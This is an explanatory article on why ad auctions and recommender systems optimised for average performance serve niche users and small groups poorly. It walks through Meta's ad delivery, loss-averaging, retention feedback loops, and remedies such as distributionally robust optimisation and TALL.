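# Why ad targeting and recommendation built for the average user serve some people poorly

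## How ad and recommender systems choose what each person sees

Advertising platforms and recommender systems automatically select much of what a person sees on social networks, shopping sites and streaming services. Advertising platforms choose among messages that advertisers pay to place, while recommender systems choose among posts, videos, songs or products, usually without payment from whoever made them. Both rank the options mainly by how likely they predict the person is to click, watch or buy, and they learn to make these predictions from records of what people did before.

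Choosing ads for each person has advantages over a newspaper page, where every reader gets the same ads. A beekeeper online can see ads for hive tools that would be wasted on most newspaper readers. But companies train and judge these systems mainly on totals and averages, so a system can score well while badly serving people who belong to small groups, have unusual tastes, cost a lot to reach, or have left little data behind. These people may miss offers they would have wanted, get weak recommendations, or see more harmful ads than others do, even where nobody intends it. This can happen at several points between the advertiser's order and the ad's appearance on the screen.

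### From the advertiser's order to the ad slot

Suppose a small firm that sells beekeeping supplies wants to advertise on Instagram, which Meta owns. According to Meta's *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023), the firm first chooses a business objective (say, purchases on its website), an audience and the content of the ad, then sets a budget. It can define the audience broadly, by age, gender, location and language, or in more detail, by interests and behaviour. It can also use information it already has, such as who has visited its site. Choosing who may see the ad is called ad targeting.

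Targeting determines only who is eligible to see an ad. The platform then chooses which of those people actually see it, a step called ad delivery, and it makes this choice each time someone reaches a spot where an ad could go. An advertiser may therefore target men and women alike and still end up with an audience mostly of one sex. Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi (2019) point out in *Toward Controlling Discrimination in Online Ad Auctions* that this delivery skew can arise merely because a rival advertiser is buying up the slots shown to women.

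When a beekeeper scrolls towards an ad slot on Instagram, Meta's system has a fraction of a second to choose an ad. Meta (2024) describes a retrieval system, Andromeda, that cuts tens of millions of ads down to a few thousand candidates, which larger models then rank. In this first step, Andromeda applies its more complex models to what Meta calls high-value ad segments, to get the best return on its computing power. Meta does not say which segments those are, but Andromeda may well use simpler models to assess an ad for a small trade than an ad for a large one.

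The ranking models need information about each person. Meta's *From User Sequences to Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a design in which a large model works in the background, condensing thousands of a person's past views, clicks and purchases into a stored string of numbers. When an ad slot comes up, a faster model combines that summary with fresh signals and information about the particular ad. Meta's engineers found that performance kept improving as the histories grew longer, and that a mix of views, clicks and purchases worked better than a history of one kind of action. This suggests that heavy users will get better predictions than people with short or one-sided records.

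### The auction

For each candidate ad, the platform predicts how likely this person is to do what the advertiser wants. This is the estimated action rate. An auction then decides which ad appears, and Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, write out Meta's rule:

total value = advertiser bid × estimated action rate + ad quality

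The ad with the highest total value wins. The bid is what the advertiser will pay for one action, such as a purchase. Multiplying the bid by the chance of that action gives roughly what one showing of the ad is worth to the advertiser. *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), a paper by Meta engineers, uses a shorter formula, which adds a "quality bid" for the user's experience to an "advertiser bid" that already represents the money value of a showing. The quality score draws on feedback, such as how often people hide the ad, and on warning signs such as sensationalised language. The highest bidder therefore does not always win, as Instagram tells its users.

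Here is how the rule might treat the beekeeper, with invented figures:

| Ad | Bid per action | Estimated action rate | Bid × rate | Ad quality | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running shoes | $20 | 1% | $0.20 | $0.03 | $0.23 |
| Mobile game | $4 | 3% | $0.12 | $0.01 | $0.13 |
| Beekeeping supplies | $30 | 0.2% | $0.06 | $0.03 | $0.09 |

The shoe ad wins, but suppose the platform based its estimate for the beekeeper too heavily on the average user, and the true chance of a purchase from the beekeeping firm is 2%. The firm's ad should then have scored $0.63 and won easily. The beekeeper misses a useful ad and the firm loses a potential customer. The platform will not find out, because it has no record of how people would have responded to ads they never saw.

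An ad can still lose when the prediction is correct. If the shoe company had bid $70, its score would have been $0.73, and the beekeeper would have seen shoes even with every estimate right. A person can therefore miss an offer either because the platform underestimates their interest or because another advertiser will pay more for their attention. Better models help only with the first problem.

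Other platforms use similar factors. Google's *About the Display Network ad auction* lists bids, campaign goals and a quality score. According to Celis and colleagues, Google and Facebook run variants of the second-price auction, in which the winner pays roughly the amount needed to beat the runner-up.

### Automatic bidding, impressions and reach

No firm could place a separate bid for every page view. In practice the advertiser hands over a budget and some instructions, and the platform bids on its behalf. Meta's *Bid Strategy*, a guide for developers, lists four sets of instructions:

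- Lowest cost without a cap: Meta raises the bid as needed and looks for the cheapest results that the budget will buy.
- Bid cap: Meta does the same but never bids above a fixed limit.
- Cost cap: Meta tries to hold the average cost per result to a figure the advertiser names, without guaranteeing it.
- Minimum return: the advertiser sets a floor for purchases divided by ad spending, so that a floor of 1.5 means $1.50 of sales for each dollar spent.

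Meta warns that costs can rise as a campaign uses up its cheapest opportunities, and that a campaign with a bid cap or a cost cap may not spend its whole budget. Money therefore goes first to people who are cheap to reach and likely to respond. Someone who would be a good customer but costs three times as much to reach may get the ad late or never, even though nobody decided to leave them out. A cost cap is a little less restrictive than a bid cap because it limits only the average cost, so the campaign can still include a few people who are expensive to reach if enough others are cheap to reach.

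This is hard for the advertiser to notice. Imana and colleagues point out that Meta does not report its bids, or the cost of reaching each user, to the advertiser. The beekeeping firm can see that it got forty sales at an acceptable price, but not which beekeepers it lost or whether it lost them because of a poor prediction or a high price.

Campaign reports also mix up impressions and reach. An impression is one showing of an ad, while reach is the number of different people who saw it at least once. A thousand impressions can mean a thousand people, or a hundred people who each saw the ad ten times, so extra impressions for a group don't necessarily mean that more of its members heard about a job or a flat. Ordinary campaigns aim at results such as clicks or purchases, but Meta's *Bidding* also lists a way for advertisers to buy a predicted reach and control how often each person sees the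 ad.

### How much of this runs without the advertiser

Advertisers increasingly leave these choices to automated tools. In December 2024, Meta's Advantage+ tools set budgets, audiences and bids automatically, and Meta counted more than a million advertisers who had used its generative AI to make over 15 million ads in a single month. By the third quarter of 2025, end-to-end automation had become the starting point for new sales, app and lead campaigns, according to PPC Land's *Meta reports 26% revenue growth amid infrastructure spending surge*. That October, Meta (2025) told investors that its "completely end-to-end AI-powered ad tools" were handling more than $60 billion of business a year. That is nearly 30% of Meta's annualized revenue, based on the $51.2 billion that Meta (2026) gives for the third quarter.

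The models behind the tools have grown and merged. Meta (2025) introduced a large ads model, GEM, whose training carries over to the company's other ad models, and by August 2026 the two-stage design for handling user histories was a core part of it. For an advertiser who accepts the automatic settings, there is almost no distinction left between targeting and delivery, because the platform proposes who may see the ad, decides who does, sets the price and often helps make the picture. When a group of people doesn't see an ad, the reason is less likely than it was a few years ago to be a choice someone made at the advertiser.

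### Recommendation without an auction

The posts around an ad are selected through much the same steps, but without payment. Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* covers suggested posts on Facebook, including those from Pages and groups a person may not follow, and notes that a separate system handles ads. The models identify candidate posts and, according to Meta, predict how likely a person is to be interested in them or interact with them. Posts with the best predictions appear near the top.

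When a recommender's feed doesn't auction places, a video about swarming bees can't lose its place to a higher bidder, but a beekeeper can still miss it if the system underrates their interest and ranks it low. This makes prediction errors easier to study in recommenders than in ad systems, where price also affects what people see.

### What the companies count

Ordinary training minimizes a model's average loss, which is its prediction error averaged over all the data points. Meta's engineers track their ranking models with a related measure, normalized entropy, which divides the model's average error by that of a simple baseline that predicts the same overall rate for everyone. Each impression counts equally in the average, so a person who sees 500 ads a week has fifty times the weight of a person who sees ten.

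Once a model is live, companies judge it by business totals. Meta reported that its work on user histories, together with other changes to its models, increased conversions (purchases and other actions that advertisers want) by 6% on Instagram and 3% on Facebook, and ad clicks on Facebook by 3.5%. Meta (2026) reported a 3% rise in conversions and a 5% rise in the click-through rate among targeted users for another ranking model, which it launched on Instagram in late 2025. Investors see even broader totals. EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth as Free Cash Flow Swings to a Deficit* (2026) reports third-quarter ad revenue of $63.06 billion, with 10% more impressions than a year earlier and a 14% higher average price per ad.

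Recommender researchers typically hide some of each user's past choices, check how high the system ranks the hidden items, and average the scores over all users. This mean ranking accuracy counts each user equally, but it can be high even when some users get poor recommendations.

There is no reason to think these figures misrepresent what they measure. A 6% rise in conversions probably means that many people saw ads that suited them better. People with unusual interests may have gained more than most, since Meta's older retrieval systems could personalise ads only to a limited degree. But the total doesn't show whether they did, and it would look the same if beekeepers, for example, had gained nothing.

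### Three ways to be poorly served

A person can miss a useful offer, receive irrelevant ones or receive harmful ones. In *Epistemic fragmentation poses a threat to the governance of online targeting*, Milano, Mittelstadt and colleagues divide the harms of advertising more finely. They separate the omission of vital content, such as a public health warning, from a "deprived context", in which a person looking for work sees no ads for local jobs. They also separate ads that are bad for anyone, such as those with false claims, from ads that exploit a particular person's weakness, such as gambling ads shown to people in deprived groups. Their scheme leaves out ads that are merely irrelevant, which is reasonable for a list of harms, but an irrelevant ad still takes a slot that could have held something useful.

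Irrelevant ads, missed offers and harmful ads leave very different traces in a platform's data. Irrelevant ads are the easiest to spot, because people ignore or hide them, and later predictions can take this into account. A missed offer produces no impression, click or complaint, and Milano and colleagues stress how hard it is for individuals to know what they are not being shown. Harmful ads can be counted as successes. If a person with a gambling problem clicks on a casino's ad, the platform records a correct prediction and one more click. The measures that companies watch most closely therefore work best for detecting irrelevant ads, the mildest of the three problems.

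### Unusual people and unusual products

In online markets, the "long tail" usually means the many products, such as books, songs or tools, that each sell in small numbers. Users also have a long tail, made up of people whose recorded tastes resemble few other people's. These are niche users, as opposed to mainstream users. The two tails only partly overlap, because a mainstream user may buy one obscure hive tool as a present, and a niche user may like an unusual combination of bestsellers. Promoting obscure products to everybody would do little for that niche user and might annoy the mainstream one.

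Niche users and demographic minorities are also different groups, though one person can belong to both. A Black American with popular tastes in music is a mainstream listener, while a white man who listens only to Renaissance lute music is a niche one. The causes of poor service can differ too. A recommender may fail the lute enthusiast because it has few similar listeners to learn from, whereas a job ad may miss women, who are not a minority, because other advertisers pay more to reach them. Evidence that job ads reach too few women is therefore weak evidence about how well a platform serves people with niche interests.

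## Why minimising average error neglects small groups

A music service can fail its lute enthusiasts without anyone intending it, simply because it trains its model to lower the average loss. If every user belongs to one group, that average is the sum of the groups' own losses, each multiplied by the group's share of the data:

average loss = α₁ × R₁ + α₂ × R₂ + …

Here α₁ is the first group's share of the data and R₁ is the average loss within it. Suppose lute enthusiasts supply 1% of the data and have a loss of 0.8. Halving their loss lowers the overall average by 0.004. Cutting everyone else's loss by 0.005 lowers it by slightly more, so if the model can make only one of these changes, training will favour the one that helps the majority. Li (2023) notes in *Metric Optimization and Mainstream Bias Mitigation in Recommender Systems* that a recommender can reach a good average with bad results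 for a minority, as long as the majority's results are excellent. In ad systems, where each impression counts equally, a small group whose members see few ads has even less weight.

The alternative is to use the worst-group loss, the largest of R₁, R₂ and so on. A group's size does not affect it. The worst-group loss can be much larger than the average loss even in a very simple case.

### One prediction for two groups

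Suppose 90% of users want the value 0 and 10% want 1, and the system has to give everyone the same prediction. For example, 0 could mean playing no lute music and 1 could mean playing only lute music. The loss is the squared distance between the prediction and the value the user wants.

| Prediction | Majority's loss | Minority's loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
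| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The prediction with the lowest average squared error is 0.1, which gives each minority user 81 times the loss of each majority user. Under squared error, a user's influence on the best prediction is proportional to their distance from it. At 0.1, each minority user is nine times as far away as each majority user, which offsets there being nine times fewer of them. If the loss were the plain distance, every user would count equally however far away they were, and the best prediction would be 0, the same as if the minority were not there.

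Only a prediction of 0.5 makes the groups' losses equal, at 0.25 for everyone. For every 100 users, moving from 0.1 to 0.5 raises the majority's total loss by 21.6 and lowers the minority's by 5.6. A smaller move, from 0.1 to 0.2, cuts the minority's loss by about a fifth and raises the average loss by only 0.01, because the average changes little near its lowest point.

Whether 0.5 is fairer than 0.1 is partly a philosophical question. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) supports its focus on the worst-served group with John Rawls's theory of justice, which favours the arrangement that is best for whoever is worst off. The paper acknowledges the standard objection that this is extremely risk-averse, since it would accept a large loss to many people for a small gain to a few. Someone can think 0.1 neglects the minority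 without thinking 0.5 is right.

### Limited models and limited data

The conflict disappears if the system can predict 0 for one group and 1 for the other. Everyone's loss is then zero, so the same model minimises both the average loss and the worst-off group's loss. Making separate predictions requires features that distinguish the two groups, a model flexible enough to treat them differently, and enough data to learn what each group wants.

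*Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) divides each group's expected error into noise, bias and variance. Noise is the error that would remain even with the best possible use of the available features. Bias comes from a model too rigid to fit the group, and variance comes from learning on a limited sample. The remedies are, respectively, better features, a more flexible model and more data.

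One study used census records of 32,561 people to test how well a model could predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. The model missed high-earning women more often than high-earning men, but this gap shrank by 40% when the training set grew from 1,000 people to 10,000. Some of the remaining gap seemed to come from the details recorded about each person. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41% of high-earning women and 16% of high-earning men, perhaps because those details explained men's pay better. Training separate models for men and women made predictions worse for both, since neither model could learn from the other group's data.

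A small group isn't always served badly. When Chen and her co-authors predicted deaths in intensive care, Hispanic patients had the lowest error of five ethnic groups, although they made up 3.4% of the sample and white patients made up 71%.

A model with too little capacity is easily confused with one that has too little data, because both can predict poorly for a small group. A model with too little capacity can't fit everyone however much data it has, and ordinary training uses the available capacity to fit the majority. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2025) shows this in a mathematical model of a recommender that condenses a large table of ratings into a small number of taste patterns. The best approximation keeps the strongest patterns. If the majority and minority like entirely different items and there is room only for the majority's patterns, the recommender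 leaves out the minority's tastes and shows minority users popular items instead.

Missing data can produce the same recommendations. If the system happens to have no ratings from minority users for the items they like, the simplest way to fill in the table is to assume that nobody likes those items. Fedorova and colleagues give examples in which as few as 2 missing entries out of 100 are enough to cause this.

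The right remedy depends on the cause. Giving a small group more weight in training helps when the model lacks the capacity to fit every group well, but it can't add facts about people that the system never recorded. Collecting more data with the same mix helps when data is scarce, but the best shared prediction in the 90/10 example would still be 0.1.

### When poorly served people leave

So far the groups have had fixed sizes. But people who get poor service may stop using a system, and the system will then have less of their data the next time it is trained. Hashimoto and colleagues describe this feedback loop with a retention equation:

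λₖ(t+1) = λₖ(t) × ν(Rₖ(t)) + bₖ

The expected number of users from group k in the next round, λₖ(t+1), is the number in this round multiplied by the fraction who stay, plus bₖ newcomers. The fraction who stay, ν, falls as the group's loss Rₖ rises. After each round, the company retrains the model on its current users.

Two groups that start out the same size can still become unequal. Suppose one group wants −1 and the other wants 1, the system again makes one shared prediction to minimise average squared error, and the fraction of each group that stays each round is e^(−loss). With equal numbers, the best prediction is 0, so each group has a loss of 1 and keeps about 37% of its users. If each group also gains 1,000 newcomers a round, both hold steady at about 1,580 users.

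Now suppose the group that wants 1 becomes slightly larger by chance. The best prediction moves towards 1, so that group's loss falls and more of its members stay, while more of the other group leave. Hashimoto and his co-authors derive a test for whether such a disturbance dies out. It compares how strongly a change in the mix of users affects the groups' losses with how much change the user numbers can absorb. Here the values are 4 and about 3.4. Because the first is larger, the equal split is unstable. A small gap grows by about 10% a round, doubling in roughly seven rounds, and the prediction eventually suits one group almost perfectly.

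This result depends on the retention rule. If people left much faster, so that the fraction who stayed was e^(−2 × loss), only 14% would remain each round. Most users in any round would then be newcomers, who arrive in equal numbers, so the equal split would be stable. The loop is most dangerous when enough people stay for past imbalances to accumulate.

In another simulation, the groups again started equal, and a single straight dividing line could classify both accurately. Ordinary training still drifted towards a line that suited one group slightly better, and after 500 rounds almost nobody from the other group was left. A model can therefore neglect a group even when it could serve everyone.

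It is unclear how strong this effect is on real platforms. Irrelevant ads are probably not the main reason people leave Instagram, so the loop may matter more for a music or video service, where recommendations are a large part of the product. A weaker version of the loop doesn't require anyone to leave. People who see nothing of interest stop clicking, and so provide less evidence of what they like.

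### Training on the hardest cases

If a company knew which group each user belonged to, it could measure the worst-group loss and train the model to reduce it. Often it doesn't know, or doesn't know which groups matter. The remedy that Hashimoto and colleagues propose, distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), needs no group labels. It works in repeated steps:

- Calculate the model's loss on each example.
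- Find the reweighting of the data, within a set limit, that makes the average loss as high as possible. This shifts weight towards examples with high losses.
- Adjust the model to lower that reweighted loss, then repeat.

The limit on reweighting is called the radius. It restricts the average squared change in the examples' relative weights, where each example starts with a weight of 1. A radius of zero gives ordinary training. To protect every group that makes up at least a share α of the data, the paper sets the radius at

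(1/α − 1)²

which is 81 when α is 10%. With that radius, no such group's loss can be higher than the reweighted loss, so training that lowers the reweighted loss also lowers the ceiling on every group's loss. In the 90/10 example, the minority's examples have the high losses at a prediction of 0.1. DRO gives them more weight until the prediction reaches 0.5, although nobody has told the system who is in the minority.

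The formula is very cautious. Putting all the weight on one 10% group requires a radius of only 9, while a radius of 81 allows all the weight to fall on 1/82 of the data, or about 1.2%. In practice, a company can use an equivalent method that ignores examples whose loss is below a threshold and squares the excess for those above it. The company can tune the threshold by trial and error.

Hashimoto and his co-authors tested DRO on software that suggests the next word as someone types. They used 366,361 tweets that an earlier study had sorted into African-American English and Standard American English. They made five mixtures of the two, with the share of African-American English ranging from 10% to 90%, and trained the software on each mixture using both the ordinary method and DRO. They then paid crowd workers to retype ten tweets in one of the dialects with help from the software, and collected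 1,000 responses on how satisfied the workers were and whether they would keep using it.

With DRO, median satisfaction for the minority dialect rose from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the fraction who would keep using the software rose from 0.7 to 0.85. Both figures fell slightly for the majority dialect. The responses came from real people, but the researchers simulated the long-term effects by putting their answers into the retention equation. They also assigned dialects to the workers, who did not necessarily speak them. The experiment shows that DRO can improve word suggestions in a minority dialect, but it is weaker evidence that DRO would keep that dialect's speakers from leaving a real service.

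### When the hardest cases are mistakes

A high loss may mean that an example comes from a neglected group or that the record is wrong. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) gives the example more weight in either case. Hashimoto and his co-authors left open whether any method could both protect unknown groups and resist bad data.

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) report in *DORO* that, on a dataset of criminal defendants, distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) did worse than ordinary training both on average and for the worst-off demographic group, and its accuracy fluctuated during training. When they removed the fifth or so of training examples with the highest losses, DRO became accurate and stable. They then reversed 20% of the labels in the cleaned data, which harmed ordinary training only slightly but made DRO perform poorly and become unstable again.

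Their proposed fix, DORO, discards a small fraction of the highest-loss examples in each batch and applies DRO to the rest. The table shows average accuracy, then worst-group accuracy, in percent, with the same kind of radius that Hashimoto's team used.

| Task | Ordinary training | DRO | DORO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting reoffending | 69.3 / 68.8 | 67.9 / 67.3 | 69.6 / 69.2 |
| Spotting blond hair in photos | 95.0 / 53.9 | 83.9 / 67.8 | 82.2 / 68.3 |
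| Spotting toxic comments | 92.0 / 64.6 | 90.1 / 65.6 | 90.1 / 67.2 |

On the photo task, DRO raised accuracy for the worst group by about 14 points but lowered average accuracy by about 11. On the toxic comment task, the differences in worst-group accuracy are within the margins of error. Zhai and colleagues also used group labels to choose the best version of each model, and found it very hard to choose well without them. A company that uses DRO because it has no group labels would therefore struggle to get results this good.

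Discarding the hardest examples is also risky, since they may include those from a very small group. It may be possible to tell such examples from mislabelled ones. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) reports that giving extra weight to high-loss images still helped when 10% or 20% of the training labels were wrong. It suggests that mislabelled images have erratic losses from one pass through the data to the next, while images from a neglected group have consistently high ones. But the paper tested how well models recognised unfamiliar images, and didn't measure how well groups of people were served.

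DRO would be especially hard to apply to ad data, because purchases are rare and partly a matter of luck. Suppose a model correctly gives a 0.2% chance that someone will buy. Under the logarithmic loss that such models commonly use, the loss is about 6.2 if the person buys and 0.002 if they don't. Applied to single impressions, DRO would put most of its weight on purchases, whoever made them, and so overestimate the chance of buying instead of finding neglected beekeepers. Comparing losses averaged over many impressions for each person or group would make more sense.

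### Larger models and recommenders

Today's models are far more flexible than the one in the 90/10 example, so they might need special training less. Several recent studies test one form of this training, group DRO, which uses known group labels to give more weight to whichever group has the highest loss.

Group DRO still seems useful for large models. *STaR-DRO* (2026) reports that a modified form of the method worked best on the largest Llama language model tested, with 70 billion parameters, and lowered the loss in all nine categories compared with ordinary fine-tuning. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Panaganti, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports a relative accuracy gain of about 10% from directing training towards harder mathematics problems. The groups in that study were levels of difficulty, so it provides little evidence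 about groups of people.

In *CTC-DRO*, Bartelds, Nandi and colleagues (2025) studied speech recognition across languages. They found that standard group DRO, a training method that gives more weight to groups with higher losses, can fail because losses in different languages aren't comparable. Longer recordings have higher losses even when the transcription is good, so the method gave Spanish extra weight even though Spanish was already among the best-served languages. Matching the lengths of recordings and limiting how much weight one language could gain lowered average error by as much as 32.9%, and error in the worst language by as much as 47.1%. Helping the worst-served group therefore need not make the average worse.

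Simpler methods may bring much of the same benefit. *Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026) examines filters that block harmful requests to image generators. One filter wrongly flagged 44% of harmless requests in Chicano English, compared with 16% in Standard American English. Retraining with group DRO reduced the bias, but most of the gain came from showing the model equal numbers of examples from each group, and little came from the worst-group objective. Similarly, weighting the two groups equally in the 90/10 example gives a prediction of 0.5 without any DRO. Equal sampling still requires a company to know the groups, which Hashimoto's method was meant to avoid.

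There is some evidence that a flexible model alone isn't enough for a recommender to serve small groups well. Fedorova and colleagues trained a recommender based on a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on data from Goodreads, a site where readers record and review books. It mostly suggested popular books to readers who would have preferred niche ones. The researchers then gave ten niche books more weight by altering the data as if 80% of the readers of popular books had each added one of the ten to their shelves, along with other books by the same authors. Recommendations for the readers of those niche books improved significantly, with very little change in overall accuracy.

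*Identifying and Upweighting Power-Niche Users to Mitigate Popularity Bias in Recommendations* (Liu, Weis and colleagues, 2025) gives extra weight to users who are very active and prefer less popular items. In tests on past data, this made recommendations less biased towards popular items and could improve overall accuracy, whereas earlier reweighting methods reduced the bias but lost some accuracy. The paper defines niche users broadly, as the half whose choices are least popular, even if many others share their tastes. The method also gives the most weight to people who already supply a lot of data, so someone with unusual tastes who rarely uses the service benefits only if a more active user shares those tastes.

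## How recommenders serve people with uncommon tastes

Most recommenders rely at least partly on collaborative filtering, which predicts what a person will like from the choices of people with similar histories. It needs no description of the items. If a listener has played many of the same albums as fifty other people, the recommender can suggest albums that those people have played and the listener hasn't.

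Recommending what similar listeners play works poorly for a lute enthusiast who has never played pop. Suppose a service looks for the fifty most similar listeners and finds two other lute enthusiasts and 48 people who have each played one lute album among hundreds of pop albums. If all fifty count equally, the service will recommend pop. Giving the closest matches more influence helps, but two people are a small sample, and the enthusiast may already know everything they have played.

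Many systems look for broad patterns of taste instead of matching each user with similar individuals, but those patterns mostly reflect mainstream users. The gap in recommendation quality between mainstream and niche users is called mainstream bias. Li, Urbano and Hanjalic (2021), in *Leave No User Behind*, use an older term, "grey sheep", for people whom collaborative filtering struggles to match with others. The group includes people who like rarely visited items and people who dislike what nearly everybody else likes.

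### Measuring taste and quality

To measure mainstream bias, researchers have to decide how mainstream each user is and how good that user's recommendations are. Pan, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Mainstream Bias via End-to-End Adaptive Local Learning*, give each user a mainstream score, which is the user's average overlap with all other users:

mainstream score = (sum of overlaps with every other user) / (N − 1)

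Here N is the number of users. The overlap between two users is the number of items both have chosen, divided by the number at least one has chosen. If one listener has played four albums, another has played six, and two albums are on both lists, they have played eight different albums between them, so their overlap is 2/8, or 0.25.

This score depends on how many films people have rated as well as on their taste. Someone who has rated five blockbusters can have an overlap of at most 0.05 with someone who has rated a hundred films, even if all five are among the hundred. The users with the lowest scores therefore probably include some people with ordinary tastes who have rated few films.

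For quality, Pan and colleagues use normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), a common measure of how high a system ranks the past choices that researchers have hidden from it. A hidden item in position i of the list earns a credit of

1 / log₂(i + 1)

which is 1 for first place, 0.63 for second, 0.5 for third and only 0.23 for twentieth. NDCG is the total credit divided by the credit of a perfect list. Suppose the researchers hid three albums, and the system ranks one first, another fourth and leaves out the third. Its credit is 1 + 0.43 = 1.43, a perfect list would earn 1 + 0.63 + 0.5 = 2.13, and the NDCG is 0.67. The version in this experiment, NDCG@20, counts only the first 20 places.

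### Films, local businesses and records

Pan and colleagues tested a standard model on film ratings from MovieLens (6,040 users), reviews of local businesses from Yelp (20,001 users) and Amazon reviews of CDs and vinyl (12,023 users). The model compresses each user's history into a short list of numbers and uses that list to predict further choices. They trained it on 70% of the data, tuned it on 10% and tested it on the remaining 20%. They then sorted the users into five equal groups by mainstream score.

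On MovieLens, the average NDCG@20 was 0.326. Scores rose with each fifth of users, from 0.235 for the least mainstream to 0.455 for the most mainstream. The other two datasets had the same order, but the sizes of the gaps between groups followed different patterns. On Yelp, the four lower groups scored between 0.069 and 0.090, while the top group scored 0.136. Yelp's recommendations seem to work unusually well for the most mainstream fifth of users, rather than unusually badly for a small niche.

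Recommenders serve people with uncommon tastes poorly partly because the model needs longer to learn those tastes. In one training run, recommendations for the most mainstream users were best after about 60 passes through the data, while those for the least mainstream users took nearly 300. A company that stops training when average performance peaks may stop too early for niche users. If it continues, the model may overfit the mainstream users, memorising their records and getting worse at predicting their new choices.

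### Expert models and shifting weights

Pan and colleagues' remedy, TALL, tackles both the shortage of similar users and the difference in pace. It works as follows:

1. Train 100 copies of the standard model together. Each copy, or "expert", can specialise in certain kinds of user.
2. For each user, check how well each expert predicts choices that were not in its training data. The final prediction is a weighted average of all the experts' predictions, in which experts with a lower loss count for more.
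3. Train in the ordinary way at first (for 40 passes in one MovieLens run), because losses jump around too much early on to be a useful guide.
4. After that, give each user a training weight that depends on how quickly their loss has fallen over the last few passes. Users whose predictions are still improving get more weight, and users whose predictions have stopped improving get less.

In the second step, the weight of expert k is

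e^(1/lossₖ) / (sum of e^(1/loss) over all experts)

If two experts have losses of 0.5 and 1, their weights are about 73% and 27%. More commonly, a system with several experts learns from the training data how to combine them, but the majority dominates that learning too. When Pan and colleagues tried this on MovieLens, the least mainstream users gained, the middle three groups lost, and the overall average fell slightly below that of the standard model.

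In the fourth step, TALL sets weights by the change in loss, whereas distributionally robust optimisation gives more weight to users with the highest loss. Niche users tend to have higher losses even when the model has learned all it can about them, so weighting by the size of the loss could give them too much weight for too long. On MovieLens, TALL gave mainstream users more weight at first and shifted towards niche users once performance for mainstream users had peaked.

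Most of the benefit to niche users came from the experts. On MovieLens, the first two steps alone raised the score of the least mainstream fifth of users from 0.235 to 0.271, and the shifting weights added only 0.003. Niche users' slower progress motivated the weights, but the weights helped the most mainstream fifth more, adding 0.014, perhaps because lower weights late in training protected those users from overfitting.

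TALL also relies on a record of the user's past choices. It checks the experts against 10% of the data, which is about one choice for someone with ten on record. It may therefore help a niche user with a long history more than one who has just joined.

### Raising the floor or closing the gap

The table compares the standard model with TALL and with a simpler remedy that gives niche users extra weight throughout training. The scores are NDCG@20, and the gaps are calculated from unrounded scores.

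| Dataset | Method | Least mainstream fifth | Most mainstream fifth | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens | Standard | 0.235 | 0.455 | 0.219 |
| | Extra weight | 0.245 | 0.453 | 0.208 |
| | TALL | 0.275 | 0.473 | 0.199 |
| Yelp | Standard | 0.069 | 0.136 | 0.067 |
| | Extra weight | 0.070 | 0.133 | 0.063 |
| | TALL | 0.077 | 0.150 | 0.073 |
| CDs and vinyl | Standard | 0.110 | 0.160 | 0.050 |
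| | Extra weight | 0.113 | 0.153 | 0.040 |
| | TALL | 0.139 | 0.201 | 0.062 |

TALL raised scores for both the most niche and the most mainstream users on all three datasets, but it narrowed the gap between them only on MovieLens. On Yelp and on CDs and vinyl, mainstream users gained more points than niche users. Giving niche users extra weight narrowed the gap on all three datasets, partly by making recommendations for the most mainstream users slightly worse.

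Someone who looked only at the gap would choose extra weight for CDs and vinyl, which would give niche record buyers a worse score, 0.113 instead of 0.139. Pan and colleagues judge their method by its effect on the worst-served users, a principle from Rawls that Hashimoto and his co-authors also used. They warn that aiming for equal scores could encourage a company to make recommendations worse for mainstream users.

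Whether the gap widened depends on how you measure it. On CDs and vinyl, TALL improved the lowest score by 26.5% and the highest by 26.1%, so the difference between them grew by a quarter while their ratio hardly changed.

For music and films, how well a recommender serves its worst-served users seems to matter more than how much better it serves everyone else. A lute enthusiast is no worse off when a pop fan gets better suggestions. But when users compete, for example for flats that go to whoever sees the listing first, better service for one group could directly harm another. A wider gap in service could also matter later if it makes mainstream users stay longer and therefore supply a growing share of the training data.

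Better service for niche users can also take a lot of computing resources. One earlier method in the comparison fits a separate model to each user, or 6,040 models on MovieLens, and scored 0.271 for the least mainstream fifth of users. TALL did slightly better with 100 models.

Li and colleagues add information about why people like things. Their system combines all of a person's reviews into one document and condenses it into a short numerical summary. It must use this summary both to predict the person's ratings and to reconstruct the original text. Reconstructing the text keeps the system from discarding unusual details that do little for average accuracy. In tests on Amazon videos and music and on a beer-rating site, predictions improved significantly for non-mainstream users and stayed about as good for mainstream ones. The method depends on reviews, which many people never write.

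In a later thesis, Li weights users during training by how mainstream they are, and finds that the accuracy of a user's recommendations is a more direct and powerful measure of this than the alternatives. Using accuracy is practical for training because it directs effort to users who get poor recommendations. But it can't be used to show that uncommon tastes cause poor recommendations, because it counts people as niche when their recommendations are poor.

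### Popularity bias

Popularity bias is a recommender's tendency to show popular items more often than users' tastes justify. It concerns which items get shown, while mainstream bias concerns how well a system serves different users. The two often occur together, but a system could recommend many obscure records and still choose the wrong ones for the lute enthusiast.

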